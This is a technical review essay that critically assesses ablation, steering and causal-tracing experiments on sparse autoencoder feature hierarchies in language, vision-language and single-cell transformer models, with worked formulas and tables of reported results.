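They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma-2-2B and their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, two small open models. Larger and sparser dictionaries had higher rates of absorption. The rate varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers. These rates are probably underestimates, because the method misses absorption in words where several latents together represent the letter or where the main latent is weakly active.

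The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. Around layer 18, the model moves information about the letter from the word's token to the last token of the prompt, where it produces the answer. After that, ablating anything at the word's token has little effect. Later layers still use the letter but read it from the last token, so an experimenter who ablates only at the word's token might wrongly conclude that these layers don't use it.

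To cover all layers, Chanin and colleagues proposed a version without ablation. It asks what share of the probe direction a latent supplies:

$$\frac{f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot p)}{x \cdot p} > \tau$$

Here *p* is the probe direction and τ is a chosen threshold. This version is faster and can allow for several absorbing latents or a weakly active parent. But like the absorption scores for the HSAE, it involves no edit and can't distinguish H from F, whereas the original rate also required an effect on the model's answer.

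### Single-token latents in six models

Latent 1085 responds to a single word and its variants. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested thousands of such latents in six models. They did not test parent latents, so their results apply only to the most specific level of a hierarchy.

They selected latents whose decoder direction was much closer to one token's input vector than to any other's. They then ran the models on 4,096 passages of web text, subtracted each latent's contribution wherever it was active, and recorded the change in that token's logit. For a "Manhattan" latent, that logit is roughly the model's score for "Manhattan" as the next word just after it has read "Manhattan".

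The dictionaries came from published collections that differ in how they decide which latents are active. GemmaScope dictionaries give each latent its own threshold. BatchTopK dictionaries keep a fixed number of latents on average, and LlamaScope dictionaries were trained to keep a fixed number for each token. For each of the seven combinations that covered a model's full depth, the table gives the number of layers with a significant drop and the median change in the logit:

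| Model and dictionaries | Significant layers | Single-token latents | Control latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | −0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 0.00000 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | −0.00038 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | −0.00043 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | −0.00120 |
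| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 0.00000 |

The drop was significant in 178 of 208 layers, but it was usually tiny. A change of −0.0024 lowers the token's odds by about a quarter of a percent. The typical effect was large only in Llama-3.1-8B, at about 31 percent. The word "necessary" therefore seems too strong for most of these latents.

According to the paper's abstract, ablations in late layers change the output directly, while those in early layers disrupt the layers that follow. In Gemma-2-2B, the average drop in the last quarter of the layers was 13 times that in the first quarter with GemmaScope, and 30 times with BatchTopK. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit this pattern. Its largest average drop was 1.83, at layer 1, and the drop at layer 30 was 0.11.

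Cho and colleagues used two kinds of control. The first consisted of other latents from the same dictionary with similar average activations, measured at the same positions in the text. The paper doesn't report how often these latents were active at those positions. Ablating an inactive latent removes nothing, which could explain why two of the control medians are zero to five decimal places.

A direction close to a token's own vector may raise that token's logit even if no layer in between uses it, because the residual stream carries the direction to the output. As a second control, the researchers therefore compared single-token latents with other latents whose directions were similarly close to the token's vector. The single-token latents had larger effects in eight of nine tests, but the matches were often poor. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the controls lowered the logit by 1.32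 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token latents, so alignment with the token may account for much of the effect there.

The paper also describes LlamaScope latents as locally redundant, because the token's rank "recovers" after 96 to 98 percent of ablations. The researchers tested this by applying the model's output step directly to the edited activation at the same layer and checking whether the token's rank stayed within twice its original value. The test therefore measures how much the rest of that activation supports the token, not whether later layers compensate for the ablation. Its results also conflict with the final logits, since Llama-3.1-8B had both the highest recovery rate and by far the largest drop in those logits.

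The effect of ablating a latent depends on the dictionary, even when the network and token are the same. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating the latent for "al", as in "et al.", lowered the logit by 0.38 with GemmaScope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. In a series of dictionaries for layer 1, reducing the number of active latents from 100 to 25 increased the average drop from 0.036 to 0.152. One explanation is that each latent has to represent more of the activation when fewer are active. If so, a small effect from ablating a parent latent may reflect how the dictionary divides the activation rather than how much the network depends on the parent.

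### Supervised dictionaries and split attributes

One way to separate the dictionary's faults from the network's behaviour is to build a better dictionary from known labels. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for a task on which earlier researchers had traced much of GPT-2 small's computation. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". The three attributes that matter are the correct name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

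For each value of an attribute, they averaged the activation over all prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average, which gave a vector for that value. An activation is approximately the overall average plus three of these vectors, one per attribute. They computed the vectors for groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, because those groups carry the attributes from one stage of the computation to the next.

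Their necessity test deletes everything a dictionary reconstructs and keeps only what it misses:

$$x' = \bar{x} + (x - \hat{x})$$

*x̄* is the average activation over the task's prompts, so it keeps grammar and other information the prompts share. If the dictionary captured everything relevant, the model should do as badly with *x̄* plus the error as with *x̄* alone. The score is 1 minus the gap between these two results, as a share of the drop from the model's usual performance to its performance with *x̄* alone. The model's usual logit difference between the two names is about 3.3. If it were 0.3 with *x̄* alone and 0.9 with *x̄* plus the error, the score would be 1 − 0.6/3.0, or 0.8.

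Sparse autoencoders trained on the task's own prompts did well on this test and on the matching sufficiency test, which runs the model on *x̂*, but those trained on general web text did not. Most reported hierarchies come from autoencoders trained on general text. If the error term contains the parent's information, ablating any number of latents may leave the model's answer unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues also tried to change single attributes by removing one latent and adding another, then checked whether the model's prediction matched its prediction for a prompt with that attribute changed. Basic sparse autoencoders were clearly worse than the supervised vectors, but newer designs trained on the task came close. In a different task, on a small model trained on children's stories, changing as many as eight latents from a dictionary trained on general stories still worked less well than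 the supervised edit.

They found two reasons why a single latent may not stand for an attribute. One is over-splitting, where a dictionary spreads an attribute over more latents than it needs. At one attention head, the dictionaries often used ten or more latents for which name comes first, an attribute with only two values. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts and had no clear meaning, and the sets mostly didn't overlap. Similar latents appeared across random seeds and training sets more often than chance would predict, so overfitting isn't the whole explanation. In an artificial example, splitting gave a lower training loss than the ideal two latents.

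The other reason is what the researchers call occlusion. The same attention head uses both names, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. But the vectors for the name the model should output are slightly longer. In the best setting, the dictionary had a reasonably accurate latent for 85 percent of those names but only 10 percent of the repeated names. When the researchers weakened the longer vectors, latents for more of the repeated names appeared. So a network can depend on a feature even when the dictionary has no latent for it that could be ablated.

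### Why ablating a parent may change nothing

These results give several reasons why zeroing an "animal" latent might leave the output unchanged even in a network that uses "animal". The simplest is absorption, even when it is only partial. In an artificial example by Chanin and colleagues, where the parent feature varied slightly in strength, the parent's latent had activation 1.00 when the parent occurred alone and 0.22 when parent and child occurred together at full strength. Zeroing that latent when the child is present would therefore remove only about a fifth of the parent's usual contribution.

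Over-splitting reduces the average effect of ablating a latent. If ten latents each represent "animal" on a different tenth of animal texts, ablating one of them removes the feature from a tenth of those texts, so the average effect over all animal texts would be a tenth of the full one. Measuring only where the latent is active avoids this, but the experimenter then learns little about the parent as a whole.

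Several latents can also carry the parent on the same text. Suppose two latents each supply half of *v*, and a later unit outputs 2*a*, capped at 1, where *a* is the amount of *v* in the activation. With both latents present, *a* is 1 and the output is 1. Ablating either one lowers *a* to 0.5 but leaves the output at 1, while ablating both lowers the output to 0. Ablating one latent at a time therefore makes each appear unnecessary, even though the unit depends only on the direction they share.

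Even removing a latent completely may have little effect if later parts of the network compensate. GPT-2 small's circuit for the name task includes backup heads, which can copy the right name when the main heads fail to. If such a backup restored 70 percent of a lost output, removing the parent would lower the output by only 30 percent. Makelov and colleagues point out that this causes problems for methods that edit one component at a time. They edited heads in groups, including the main heads together with their backups.

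Thus a null result for a single parent latent is weak evidence that the network ignores the parent.

### Ablating families and subspaces

Ablating the parent latent together with every child latent that carries part of *v* would address absorption and splitting, but it would show only that the family matters, not whether the network reads the parent separately. Zeroing the whole family also removes the child residuals, so on dog text it eliminates both "animal" and "dog" in both H and F.

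A better edit removes only the parent's component from each member of the family *S*:

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

Here *v̂* is the parent direction scaled to length 1. A second edit removes each child's residual and leaves the parent's component. The follow-up experiment on "short" made roughly this edit for a single latent.

Removing the entire component of *x* along *v̂* also removes what the error term and any latents outside the family contribute in that direction. If this lowers the parent's output much more than the family edit does, the family is incomplete. When several directions represent the parent, the experimenter can remove the component of *x* in the subspace they span. Neither edit prevents later layers from compensating.

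Removing more information generally does more damage, so both edits need controls of the same size. For a family of 50 latents, the control should be 50 unrelated latents that are active on the same tokens and whose combined contribution is about as long as the vector the family edit removes. Matching only the number of directions isn't enough. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 entries, so a random direction contains on average less than 0.05% of an activation's squared length, and removing it hardly changes anything.

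Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, compared sets of equal size, though not in a language model and not for families. Their model solves puzzles by repeatedly updating a slow and a fast internal state. Its name refers to these two states, not to general and specific features. They zeroed either the 50 latents with the strongest activations or 50 random ones:

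| Task and measure | Top 50 latents | Random 50 latents | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, correct cells | −3.63 points | −3.40 points | 0.43 |
| Maze, valid paths | −2.99 points | −3.35 points | 0.18 |
| ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, correct colours | +1.27 points | +1.28 points | 0.94 |

Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the computation is spread across the internal state instead of depending on a small set of latents. Without the random sets for comparison, the loss of 3.63 points could have been mistaken for evidence that the top latents were important.

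But the error term could also explain the result. The paper describes encoding the state, zeroing the chosen latents and decoding the result, but it doesn't mention adding the error back. It also compares the outcome with the original model. If the edit left out the error, zeroing either set of latents would include the same damage from imperfect reconstruction. A second version of the model, trained with gradients through all its steps, lost 29.64 points with the top latents zeroed and 29.63 with random ones zeroed. One would expect such similar losses if reconstruction caused nearly all of the damage. Running the model on the full reconstruction, with no latents zeroed, would distinguish between the two explanations.

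## Steering with parent and child directions

Steering avoids some of the problems that make ablation results hard to interpret. Adding the "animal" direction should have an effect even if several latents encode the concept or later layers would compensate for its removal. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) uses steering for this reason to study latents in Gemma-3-4B. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed behaviour already known to be tied to it.

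Steering with a parent direction raises the parent's output in both H and F, so the experimenter also has to steer with child directions and compare the effects.

### The families in HiPACE

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, made this comparison in Pythia-160m, a small open language model. They took families of nouns from WordNet, each with four to ten children that the model reads as single tokens. Their example of a family is "fruit", with "apple", "banana" and "pear" as children. In their theory, each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a residual:

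$$u_i = v + \alpha r_i$$

Here *v* and the residuals have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and α sets how much the children differ. When *k* children are active together, a dictionary can represent each of them exactly with *k* latents, or represent only what they share with one. If each active latent costs λ, the first option costs λ*k*. The second costs λ + α²*k*, where α²*k* is the squared error from leaving out the residuals. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

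$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for this outcome, in which the parent's latent replaces the children's latents. The term usually refers to a different effect, studied by Chanin and colleagues, in which a child's latent takes over the parent's component.

The first test of the theory in a real dictionary failed. For each of 50 families, the researchers recorded the largest share of the family's words on which any single latent was the strongest. Families with a higher predicted threshold should have had a lower share. The preregistered plan required a correlation of −0.6 or below, but the correlation was +0.41. The researchers attributed this mainly to family size, because in a small family a single latent is more likely to be the strongest on a large share of the words by chance.

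They then developed a second measure, which compares how well the dictionary's decoder directions match the family's direction with how well they match the children's. They derived the family's direction from activations, using the family mean at layer 6 and the centred first principal component at layer 11. They chose this measure using the first set of families, then applied it unchanged to new ones. After they controlled for family size, the correlation was −0.605 for 75 families at layer 6 and −0.914 for 41 families at layer 11. Random groups of siblings did not reproduce either result.

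The frozen test makes it unlikely that the second measure worked only because the researchers had fitted it to the first families. But the measure involves no edit, so it doesn't show what later layers do with the families. With family size controlled, the predicted threshold depends only on α², so the correlation shows only that the dictionary treats tight and loose families differently.

### Six edits at layer 6

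For that, Zhang and colleagues edited the residual stream at layer 6 and measured the logit margin of the true parent category, which is how far its logit leads the alternatives. At a strength of 1.0, the median shifts were as follows:

| Edit | Median shift in the parent's margin |
|---|---|
| Add the parent direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the child direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the parent direction with its sign reversed | −0.0474 |
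| Add a random direction | −0.0003 |
| Add an orthogonalised random direction | −0.0009 |
| Ablate the parent direction | −0.0086 |

The effects are small, with a shift of 0.0523 raising the odds by about 5 percent. They depend on the direction, since random directions had almost no effect and reversing the sign reversed the shift. Another family's direction would be a stricter control, because a random direction has little in common with the representation of any noun.

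Ablating the parent direction had about a sixth of the effect of injecting it. If the margin responds in proportion to the edit, the injection added roughly six times as much of the parent direction as the prompts normally contained. Alternatively, later layers may have compensated for the ablation. The table doesn't include an ablation of the child direction, so parent and child can be compared only through two injections, for which the paper gives medians but no intervals.

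### What the tie allows

Under F, adding *v* to dog text raises "animal" by the same amount as adding *r*<sub>dog</sub>. The tie between parent and child is much weaker evidence for F than it would be if the researchers had added the residual alone, because the child direction in HiPACE's model is *v* + α*r*, which already contains the parent.

Suppose that the two injected vectors had the same length. Scaling *v* + α*r* to length 1 leaves a parent part of 1/√(1 + α²). If the parent's margin depended only on *v*, the child should then have had a smaller effect than the parent. For the two to tie, the residual would have to make up the difference:

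| α | Parent part of the child vector | Child's expected shift if only *v* matters | Shift that *r* alone must cause for a full tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.0520 | 0.0026 |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.0468 | 0.0123 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.0370 | 0.0217 |
| 2 | 0.447 | 0.0234 | 0.0323 |

If α was around 1, a full tie would mean that the residual is about 41 percent as effective as the parent direction. The network would then get "fruit" partly from what distinguishes an apple from other fruit, which doesn't fit a purely separate reading of the parent.

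But if α was very small, the two vectors were nearly the same, and we can learn nothing from the tie. If only *v* mattered, α would have to be about 0.06 or less for the two shifts to agree to four decimal places.

The vectors may also have had different lengths. A child direction left at its full length contains all of *v*, so a network that reads only *v* would produce an exact tie at every α. In that case, the result is what H predicts.

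The medians may also agree so closely because the parent and child edits were identical. If the injected vectors were the dictionary's closest decoder directions, the same latent could have been the closest match for both parent and child, which would be unsurprising in a dictionary that keeps one latent for a whole family. Two medians can also coincide even when the effects differ within individual families.

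The paper gives no cosine between the injected vectors, which would help to choose among these explanations. There is reason to expect a high one. The mean of a family's *K* children is not exactly *v*, because it also contains a little of every residual. Its cosine with each child is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \alpha^2/K}{1 + \alpha^2}}$$

At α = 1, this cosine is 0.79 with four children and 0.74 with ten, compared with 0.71 for the true parent direction. At α = 0.5 with four children, it is 0.92. It could be higher in a real network, since the activations of most nouns have much in common. Subtracting the average activation of all nouns would remove what they share, but the paper mentions centring only for layer 11.

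The missing test is to inject the child residual alone, at the same length as the parent direction. If the network reads the parent separately, as in H, the injection should raise "apple" relative to "banana" but leave the margin of "fruit" roughly unchanged. If the network uses detectors for each kind of fruit, as in F, the injection should raise "fruit" as well, at least on text that already activates the apple detector.

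The family mean is good enough for this purpose. In HiPACE's model, subtracting it from a child's direction gives

$$u_i - \bar{u} = \alpha\,(r_i - \bar{r})$$

where *ū* is the mean of the children's directions and *r̄* is the mean of their residuals. The parent direction cancels completely, even though the mean is an imperfect estimate of it. What remains is the child's own residual and a small push away from its siblings.

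Zhang and colleagues recognise the problem and attribute the effect to a family subspace rather than a unique parent direction. They call for orthogonalised comparisons of parent and child, with confidence intervals across families. That seems the right conclusion from a tie, although "family subspace" could still mean a single direction that both vectors share.

### Steering with all of a parent's children

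Another approach is to treat a parent as the group of its children and steer with all of them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascaded Sparse Autoencoders Learn Multi-Level Visual Concepts in Multimodal LLMs*, did this in a model that describes images. They trained two autoencoders together. The first had 20,000 latents and reconstructed the model's activations. The second had 10,000 latents and reconstructed the decoder directions of the first. Each latent in the first autoencoder became the child of the latent in the second that its decoder direction activated most. One parent, which they labelled "vehicle", had children for trucks and jeeps.

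The steering experiment used Qwen3-VL-4B and edited one layer of the part that processes images. The researchers picked ten parents at random and tested each on 100 images:

1. They found the average activation of the parent's children on the ten training images that best represented the group.
2. To insert the concept, they set every child to three times that average. To remove it, they set every child to minus three times the average.
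3. They passed the autoencoder's reconstruction to the rest of the model, which described the image in one short sentence.
4. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the sentence expressed the concept, without knowing which edit had produced it.

| Latents changed | Concept appeared | Concept removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Random | 10.8% | 12.4% |
| Matched group from a Matryoshka dictionary | 40.7% | 25.2% |
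| Best single child | 58.4% | 35.6% |
| All children of the parent | 67.8% | 40.5% |

The removal test used only images whose unedited description mentioned the concept, so the 0.0 percent follows from how the images were chosen. The 12.4 percent for random latents may be partly due to damage from the reconstruction, since the edit doesn't appear to add the reconstruction error back.

The full group did better than its best member, by 9.4 points for insertion and 4.9 points for removal. But the group intervention was also stronger, because each child in the group was set to the same value as the single child. Suppose a parent has four children with directions *v* + *r*<sub>i</sub>. Their sum, 4*v* plus the four residuals, is about 3.2 times as long as one child's direction. A single child at 3.2 times the strength might have done as well as the group, but Zhao and colleagues don't report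 that comparison.

Even at equal strength, the group could steer better for reasons other than a hierarchy. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding latents with similar representations improves steering, and these latents don't need to share a parent in the dictionary.

The other baselines also have problems. The main text describes the random baseline as a group of the same size as the family, but the appendix describes it as a single latent. If the appendix is right, the baseline doesn't control for the number of latents changed. The Matryoshka groups contained the latents that ranked highest on the same training images, so the groups didn't follow any parent-child links. That comparison may show which dictionary has better latents for steering, but not which has the better hierarchy.

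### A parent against a sum of its children

In these experiments the researchers never injected the second-level direction itself, so they don't show whether a parent direction does anything that its children can't do together. One could compare the two at equal length, but the expected difference is small. A sum of children with weights *w*<sub>i</sub> has the following cosine with *v*:

$$\cos\Big(v, \sum_i w_i u_i\Big) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2 \, \frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{(\sum_i w_i)^2}}}$$

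With four children and α = 1, the cosine is 0.89 for equal weights and still 0.81 if one child has seven times the weight of each of the others. An arbitrary sum of the children with positive weights is therefore a fairly good substitute for the parent. We would learn little if the parent direction and such a sum worked equally well.

A difference between children is much more informative. "Apple" minus "banana" lies entirely within the family's subspace but contains no *v*. If later layers use the parent direction, adding *v* should raise "fruit" far more than adding such a difference at the same length. If the two had similar effects, the subspace would matter but *v* would have no special role in it. With this comparison, an experiment could reject the conclusion about a family subspace in HiPACE.

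### Editing part of a latent

A second dictionary trained on decoder directions can also help an experimenter change one part of a latent and keep the rest. In their paper, Leask and colleagues used such a dictionary to split an "Einstein" latent into parts. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Bart, Michael and Patrick, who also worked on that paper, tested whether these parts, which they called meta-latents, could steer GPT-2 small. They trained their second dictionary, which had 2,304 meta-latents, on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. An average of four meta-latents were active for each direction.

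Meta-latents resemble parents because many latents share them. In one example, a dictionary of 24,576 latents had a single latent for the word "talk", with one meta-latent for talking and speaking. In a dictionary twice as large, this latent had split into seven, including one for "talk" as a noun and one for "talk" at the start of a sentence. The meta-latent for talking was active for each of these latents that the post lists, usually along with other meta-latents for what distinguished that use, which is again the pattern *v* + α*r*.

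The steering test used the cities Tokyo and Paris, each of which had its own latent. When the researchers switched off the Tokyo latent and switched on the Paris latent in prompts about Tokyo, the model favored the answers for Paris on country, language, continent and currency. They then tried a partial edit, rebuilding the Tokyo latent without its parts for cities, names starting with T, and Japan, and adding a part from the Paris latent that represents features of Romance-language words.

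The table gives the lead of Tokyo's answer over Paris's, computed from the log-probabilities in the post. A negative number means the model gave Paris's answer a higher probability.

| Attribute | No edit | Whole Paris latent | Romance-language part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country: Japan over France | 5.79 | −9.32 | 0.99 |
| Language: Japanese over French | 6.84 | −4.28 | −1.34 |
| Continent: Asia over Europe | 2.44 | −1.30 | 1.25 |
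| Currency: yen over euro | 3.77 | −0.89 | −1.77 |

After the partial edit, the model still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia, but gave its language as French and its currency as the euro. The edit was less selective than these answers suggest, because it also cut the odds of Japan over France from about 326 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. The researchers call some of the results marginal.

The labels also poorly predict what the parts do. The model still preferred Japan after the researchers removed the part labelled "references to Japan", presumably because other latents or the word "Tokyo" itself supplied that information. In another edit, a part for words containing "-us" made the model place Tokyo in France, and the researchers found no satisfactory explanation.

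The successful edits came from trying all 256 combinations of the two cities' eight meta-latents, so some selective edits may have turned up by chance. A fairer test would choose the combination on one pair of cities and apply it to others. The post reports partial edits for only one pair, in one small model, and not every combination of attributes could be edited. The result supports the idea that decoder directions contain parts with separate effects, but it doesn't compare a parent with its children. One could make that comparison with the "talk" family by adding the shared meta-latent for talking, then adding only the part that makes "talk" a noun, and seeing whether each changes its own output.

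### What happens to the children

When an experimenter adds a parent direction, the children could rise together, one could rise more than the others, or they could stay unchanged while only the parent's outputs change. Neither HiPACE nor Zhao and colleagues' study can distinguish these outcomes, because HiPACE measured only the parent's margin and Zhao and colleagues' judge recorded only whether the concept appeared.

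Park and colleagues' geometry predicts an even rise in all the children's logits at the last step of a language model. A change in only the parent's outputs, as happens when H receives more of *v*, would be stronger evidence that an earlier layer reads the parent direction separately.

If adding the parent direction raises one child more than the others, this suggests that the child detectors combine the parent direction with other evidence. Suppose F processes a text with a faint hint of a dog, 0.3*r*<sub>dog</sub>. Adding 1.3*v* activates the dog detector but not the cat detector, while adding 2*v* activates both. The parent direction would then activate one child's detector at moderate strength and all of them at high strength.

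Generated text can hide the fact that an edit raised the logits of all the animals equally, because a model that has to describe an animal in a sentence will usually name one. Once it has written "dog", it will keep writing about dogs. The experimenter should therefore measure the logits of all the children before the model writes its first word, and report the average increase and how much the increases varied.

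### Limits of steering

In any steering experiment, a small edit keeps the activation close to what ordinary text produces, but its effect may be too small to interpret. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), edits of a quarter of a standard deviation changed the probability of the answer by a median of 0.02 to 0.09 percent. The paper compared these effects with a coefficient that researchers could use to select latents without steering. The coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect, and had the wrong sign for between 21 and 50 percent of the pairs tested. Steering a latent that looks like a good "animal" parent from its activations may therefore have little effect on the probability of animal words, or even lower it.

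Almost any large edit produces visible effects. Danilov and colleagues steered with twice a latent's highest recorded activation. They kept a latent only if, in at least two of six groups of 12 outputs, a language model judged that at least 10 outputs showed the latent's effect. They also tested 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 72 percent passed at layer 9, 60 percent at layer 17 and 40 percent at layer 22. Most of these random directions had no coherent effect across the groups, unlike most of the selected latents, and none made the model behave like an assistant when it was playing another character. Since a consistent change isn't enough, the experimenter has to predict which words should change before steering, and check that unrelated directions of the same length don't change them too.

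Testing only one strength can also be misleading. On text unrelated to animals, F doesn't respond to *v* until its strength exceeds 1.5, so a weak edit would suggest that the parent direction does nothing, whereas H responds in proportion to the strength from the start. HiPACE's six edits used one strength, and testing several would help to distinguish a direct reading from a threshold. Danilov and colleagues found a real latent that behaved less simply, with an effect that depended on strength in a way they could not easily interpret.

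As with single-token latents, steering with a direction can have some effect even if no later layer uses it, just because it is similar to the measured direction. To estimate this passive effect, Danilov and colleagues fitted a line to 40 random latents, predicting each latent's effect from its cosine with the measured direction. They then subtracted the predicted effect from the observed one. The same correction would suit a comparison of parent and child directions. If the "fruit" and "apple" directions are both close to the output direction for "fruit", steering with either could have the same effect for that reason alone.

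Finally, steering can succeed through a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose that text about animals activates a direction *c* that no later layer uses. Later layers raise "animal" in response to a perpendicular direction *w*, but ordinary text never activates *w*. Adding *c* + *w* raises "animal", although the network normally uses neither direction to recognise animals.

Ablation doesn't necessarily expose the mistake. Removing the part of *c* that lies along *c* + *w* leaves

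$$c - \tfrac{1}{2}(c + w) = \tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{1}{2}w$$

The edit has introduced a negative amount of *w*, which lowers "animal", so the direction appears both necessary and sufficient. Including *w* does little to help a dictionary reconstruct ordinary activations, so the decoder directions of a dictionary trained only for that purpose should be fairly safe from this problem. Directions optimised for their effect on the output are more likely to have it. In either case, the experimenter can split the steering direction into a part along which ordinary activations vary and a remainder, then steer with each separately. If most of the effect comes from the remainder, the result is weak evidence about how the network normally uses the parent.

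## Effects on features in later layers

Ablation and steering experiments usually measure a model's output. But a later layer can use the "animal" feature without changing the probability of any word being measured, and in many contexts no animal word is likely enough for its probability to change much. Experimenters can avoid both problems by ablating a latent in one layer and recording how the latents in later layers change.

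### Measuring a causal edge

A causal edge runs from a source latent in one layer to a target latent in a later layer if ablating the source changes the target. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, measured such edges in Geneformer and scGPT. These are transformers that process lists of a cell's genes instead of sentences. The procedure needs a sparse autoencoder at both layers:

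1. Ablate the source latent, keeping the reconstruction error, and record the later layer's activations with and without the ablation.
2. Encode both with the later layer's autoencoder and subtract one code from the other, which gives the change in every target latent.
3. Repeat this for many inputs and compute an effect size for each target:

$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\text{mean change in the target}}{\text{standard deviation of the change}}$$

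Kendiukhov kept an edge if the absolute effect size was above 0.5 and the target moved in the same direction in more than 70 percent of cells. These thresholds select for consistent effects, which may be small. A target that rises by about 0.01 in every cell, with a standard deviation of 0.005, has an effect size of 2, while one that rises by 3 in half the cells and falls by 3 in the other half has an effect size of zero.

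An edge also doesn't prove that any layer has read the source. The residual stream carries the source's decoder direction forward, and the later encoder may respond to it directly. If we ignore the rescaling that normalisation applies, the input to target latent *j* changes by

$$-f_i(x)\,(e_j \cdot d_i) + e_j \cdot c$$

where *e*<sub>j</sub> is the target's encoder direction and *c* is the change in what the layers in between add. Only the second term is evidence of reading. The experimenter can compute the first term without running those layers, and should subtract it. For example, Kendiukhov describes a layer 5 latent for DNA metabolism as reinforcing itself, because ablating it lowers latents with the same label in layers 6 and 10. We would see the same two edges if the layers in between ignored the direction altogether.

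### Causal edges and co-activation in single-cell models

Kendiukhov's dictionaries have 4,608 latents for each of Geneformer's 18 layers. Kendiukhov ablated 120 latents, 30 in each of layers 0, 5, 11 and 15, in 200 cells, and reports 52,116 edges to 26,338 different targets. The number of edges is doubtful because the paper's counts for the four source layers add up to 164,872. In 80.1 percent of the edges, ablating the source lowered the target. Kendiukhov calls these edges inhibitory, but a drop after ablation means that the source normally supports the target.

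Kendiukhov then compared the causal targets with co-activation targets, which are latents that are active together with some earlier latent more often than expected by chance. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Layers | Causal targets | Causal targets that are also co-activation targets | All latents that are co-activation targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1,113 | 90.6% | 89.0% |
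| 5 to 11 | 996 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 881 | 91.7% | 91.3% |

The last column undermines the paper's conclusion that the overlap validates both methods. Almost every latent was a co-activation target of something, so a random set of latents would have overlapped about as much. The overlap expected by chance is probably even higher, because a latent that is never active can't be a target of either kind.

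The comparison also covers only targets, not the edges that link sources to them. The two analyses had no source latents in common, so they can't show whether a given latent's causal targets are the ones it is active with. The overlap could arise whether causal edges follow co-activation closely or hardly at all.

Other results in the paper suggest that the edges depend heavily on the dictionary. Source and target shared a biological label in 52.9 percent of the edges with labels at both ends. This share rose to 68.8 percent with dictionaries trained on several tissues instead of one cell line, although the model and the test cells were the same. Switching to test cells from other tissues then cut the number of edges per source between layers 0 and 5 from 236 to 75, but the share barely changed, at 68.5 percent. These shares are hard to interpret without a figure for random pairs, since some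 linked pairs have more than a hundred labels in common.

Researchers could apply the procedure to language models almost unchanged, but they have little reason to expect the same numbers. Kendiukhov chose the sources for their rich biological labels and didn't sort them into parents and children. One edge does run from a specific latent to a more general one, from "DNA repair" in layer 0 to "DNA damage response" in layer 1, with an effect size of −1.87. A dictionary on a later layer of F, which computes "animal" from its child detectors, would produce such edges. But the edge would also appear in H if the "DNA repair" latent had absorbed part of the general feature.

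### Tracing every latent in a layer

A follow-up, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), traced all 4,065 latents in Geneformer's layer 5 that were active on at least 0.1 percent of inputs. Using the same thresholds, it found 1,393,850 edges to layers 6, 11 and 17, about 2.5 percent of all possible pairs. The median latent had 284 edges, eight had none, and the most connected had 2,138. Of the 20 latents with the most edges, eight had no biological label. An experimenter who picks parents by their labels could therefore miss some of the most influential latents.

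The follow-up used only 20 cells, so some edges may be due to chance, but the counts are similar to those from 200 cells. The average latent in the follow-up had 171 edges to layer 6 and 63 to layer 17, compared with 191 and 62 for the labelled latents in the first study.

Kendiukhov also ablated latents in groups. The joint effect of ablating two latents was about 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and for three latents it was about 0.59 times the sum, which Kendiukhov interprets as redundancy. The joint effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 cases, which the paper takes as evidence that the model has no logical gates that need several latents at once.

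For ablations, the inference should be reversed. F's dog detector needs both *v* and *r*<sub>dog</sub>. Removing either one switches it off and removing both has no further effect, so the joint effect is half the sum of the separate effects. If the latents are redundant, removing one has little effect but removing both has a large one, so the joint effect exceeds the sum.

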